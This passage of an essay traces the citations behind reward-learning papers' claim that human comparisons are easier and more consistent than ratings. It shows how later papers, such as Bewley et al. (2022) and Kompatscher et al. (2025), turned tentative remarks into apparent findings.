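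A year later, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) wrote without that caution in *Reward Learning with Trees*, in which they train reward models made of simple rules that people can read. They write that comparison labels are popular, citing the 2017 paper among others, and that the approach "has a firm psychological basis". They cite work for each of three claims: people find it mentally easier to judge relative quality than absolute quality, their relative judgments vary less, and this is partly because they don't have to keep a scale in working memory, where it can shift over time and bias their answers.

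Of the deep reward-learning papers covered here, this is the first that clearly cites work on human judgment as a reason to prefer comparisons to ratings, though an earlier one may have done the same. The passage gives two reasons: comparisons are easier to make than ratings, and they are more consistent because a person's rating scale drifts. Brochu's group had described the same drift, and the resemblance is probably not a coincidence.

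Bewley and colleagues cite "Eric et al., 2007" for the drifting scale. This is almost certainly the 2007 paper on design tools by Eric Brochu, Nando de Freitas and Abhijeet Ghosh, with Brochu's first name in place of his surname. That paper cites a statistics handbook for this point. Bewley and colleagues support the claim that relative judgments are easier with a 2020 work by Nils Wilde and others, and a 1975 work by Kendall. Brochu's paper also cites Kendall's 1975 handbook, *Rank Correlation Methods*, on the advantages of choices over ratings. The shared reference suggests that Bewley and colleagues, writing in 2022, took Kendall from Brochu's paper too, though the book is standard enough that they could have found it elsewhere.

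Two of the four references behind the "firm psychological basis" lead to a paper on choosing the look of computer-generated materials and to handbooks on analysing rankings. Bewley and colleagues introduce the claims as "experimental results", but a handbook is an indirect source for such results, even if it describes experiments. The passage omits better evidence from Carterette's and Shah's groups, whose studies had measured people at both tasks and mostly favoured comparisons. It also omits Kreutzer's study, whose results were mixed.

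The fourth reference, for the claim that relative judgments vary less, is to a 2018 work by Guo and co-authors. Guo's and Wilde's publications both came out after June 2017, so they can't be why Christiano's team chose comparisons for its 2017 design, though any excellent measurements in them would show that the choice was a good one. The older references could have influenced the team, since a member could have read Brochu's 2007 paper in time. But a 2022 citation by researchers at the University of Bristol and the technology company Thales doesn't show what anyone at OpenAI or DeepMind had read five years earlier.

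The same caution applies to Leike's 2018 paper, even though half of its authors had also worked on the 2017 paper. Those authors may have already known Thomaz and Breazeal's work in 2017 and seen no need to mention it in a paper about an algorithm. Or they may have looked for support during the 17 months between the papers, when they were writing a long survey of the problem and needed a reference for each statement.

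The 2022 passage cites the 2017 paper for the popularity of comparisons and, in the same sentence, asserts that comparisons have a psychological basis. A reader who sees this passage first could easily assume, wrongly, that the 2017 team started from the psychology.

### A citation that loses its "allegedly"

More recent work can present as a finding what was earlier a tentative remark. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) write that learning from people's comparisons is more efficient than learning from their demonstrations. They support this with three references, whose citation codes match Akrour's *APRIL*, the 2012 article by Fürnkranz's group, and a 2017 survey of preference-based reinforcement learning by Christian Wirth and colleagues.

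Programs supplied the labels in both 2012 papers, so neither measured how efficiently people make comparisons. Akrour and colleagues had only called preferences "allegedly less demanding" than demonstrations. By 2025, the claim appears without "allegedly" and reads like the summary of a result. Even if true, it would compare preferences with demonstrations, not with ratings.

Kompatscher and colleagues are otherwise critical of pairwise comparison, which they describe as laborious because even a simple behaviour can take more than 700 comparisons. Their alternative shows a person a map of everything the agent has done, with similar behaviours grouped together. The person picks two groups of clips and says which is better. In an evaluation, experts recorded 86.7% more preferences this way than with single pairs. In simulations on robot tasks, the agents earned 69% more reward.

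These results concern how many clips to compare at once, and the baseline was comparing single pairs rather than giving scores. But the interface blurs the line between comparing and rating, because sorting clips into a preferred and an unpreferred group is close to rating them on a two-point scale with the other clips in view for reference. Christiano had thought that raters needed to know what else the system could have done, but that real evaluators could not survey all the possibilities. A map of the agent's behaviour provides some of that context, and it would help people who score clips as well as people who compare them.
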